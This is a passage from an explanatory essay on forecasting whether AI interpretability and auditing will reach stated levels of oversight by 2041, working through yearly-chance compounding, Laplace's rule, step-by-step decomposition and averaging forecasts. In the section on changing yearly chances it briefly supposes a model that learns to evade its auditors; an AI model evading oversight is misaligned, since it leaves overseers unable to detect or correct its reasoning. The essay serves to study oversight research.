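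Explaining everything a worm does is also a larger task than finding out whether a model reasoned about people. The worm and the chip are therefore reasons to doubt that a complete map will quickly bring understanding, but we can't use them to predict when Garrabrant's problem will be solved.

### What does a constant yearly chance imply?

With no trend to extend, a forecaster could start by guessing the chance of success in any one year. If that chance is p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in T years is

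1 − (1 − p)^T

Small differences in the guessed yearly chance change the forecast a great deal. Over the fourteen years to 2041, a yearly chance of 2% compounds to a total chance of about 25%, 5% to about 51%, and 10% to about 77%.

Tetlock and colleagues found that most of their forecasters raised their probability estimates too little as the forecast period grew longer. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance over five years should give it about 41% over 25, if the risk stays constant.

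The yearly chance of reaching Level 3 is unlikely to stay constant. Level 3 depends on methods that don't exist yet, so the chance of reaching it in 2027 is close to zero. If the chance were zero for six years and 5% a year for the next eight, the total would be 34% instead of 51%. AI systems that can do good research might raise the yearly chance steeply, while a model that learned to evade its auditors could lower it.

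Assuming a constant chance of success each year also leaves out what forecasters learn from failure. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 10% chance of being solved each year. The chance of success in the first year is 5%, as in the simple calculation, but the chance over fourteen years is only about 39%, half the 77% for a problem known to be solvable. If ten years passed without success, the probability that the problem was solvable would fall from 50% to about 26%, and the chance of success in the eleventh year would be 2.6%.

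Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the yearly chance of success from the record so far. It initially treats every possible yearly chance as equally likely, then adjusts for each year that passes. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). Counting from 2020, the field has failed for six years, and the rule gives a 67% chance of success in the next fourteen. Counting from 2015, it has failed for eleven, and the chance falls to 54%. The estimate therefore depends on an arbitrary starting date, and the rule does not account for the problem being unusually hard.

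### Breaking the forecast into steps

A more informative method is to list the steps that have to happen and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that every step succeeds. The estimates below only illustrate how a sceptic, a moderate and an optimist might reason.

| Step or result | Sceptical | Middling | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
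| Serious research continues until 2041 | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Level 2 holds for frontier models | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Researchers reach level 3 | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Level 4 follows before the deadline | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Result: chance of level 3 | 2% | 17% | 54% |
| Result: chance of level 4 | 0.2% | 5% | 32% |

The middle estimates correspond to a yearly chance of about 1.3% for level 3 and 0.4% for level 4. A constant yearly chance of 2% is more optimistic than either. Garrabrant assumed that people would really try, so anyone judging his guess could leave out the first step, which would raise the middle estimate for level 4 from 5% to 6%.

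To see which input matters most, start with the middling column and change one step at a time.

| Step changed | Chance of level 4 with the sceptical input | With the optimistic input |
|---|---|---|
| Research continues | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Level 2 holds for frontier models | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Researchers reach level 3 | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Level 4 follows | 1.7% | 10.2% |

The chance of reaching level 3 affects the forecast most. It is the least certain input, with values ranging from 5% to 60%. Doubling any input doubles the result, so this range changes the forecast by a factor of twelve. Researchers have some evidence about level 2 from today's models, but none has yet measured how often a tool misses reasoning about people.

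One trap in this method is forgetting that each step's chance assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose networks are equally likely to be easy or hard to understand. If they are easy, level 3 has a 90% chance and, if level 3 succeeds, level 4 has an 80% chance. If they are hard, each has a 10% chance. The chance of reaching both levels is then about 37%. Averaging the figures for each step separately gives 50% and 45%, which multiply to about 23%. This is too low because success at level 3 would be evidence that networks are easy to understand.

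A forecaster can also go wrong by splitting a plan into ever smaller steps and hesitating to give any of them more than 80%, which can make almost anything look unlikely. Four steps at 80% each give 41% overall, while eight give 17%.

Garrabrant's guess allowed any method of oversight, and the list may also leave out some that could succeed without these steps, such as a reliable lie detector for AI. If such a method had an independent 5% chance of success, the middling total for level 4 would almost double, to about 10%.

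Forecasters could also average several people's forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues found that this helped most with their 25-year forecasts. The average of the three results for level 4 is about 13%, more than twice the middle result, because the optimist's 32% raises it. So how much weight the optimist deserves matters more than the exact numbers in the middle column.

Discussion may not settle how much weight such a forecast deserves. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and highly accurate general forecasters spent four months explaining their views on threats to humanity. Neither group materially changed the other's mind.

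Listing the steps can at least show which evidence should change each forecaster's mind. Tetlock and colleagues give an example in which two people reach the same forecast for opposite reasons, and that could happen here. Suppose one forecaster gives level 3 a 90% chance, and level 4 a 20% chance if level 3 is reached, while another gives 20% and 90%. Both then put the chance of level 4 at 18%. If auditors reached level 3 in 2035, the first forecaster would raise that estimate only to 20%, but the second would raise it to 90%.
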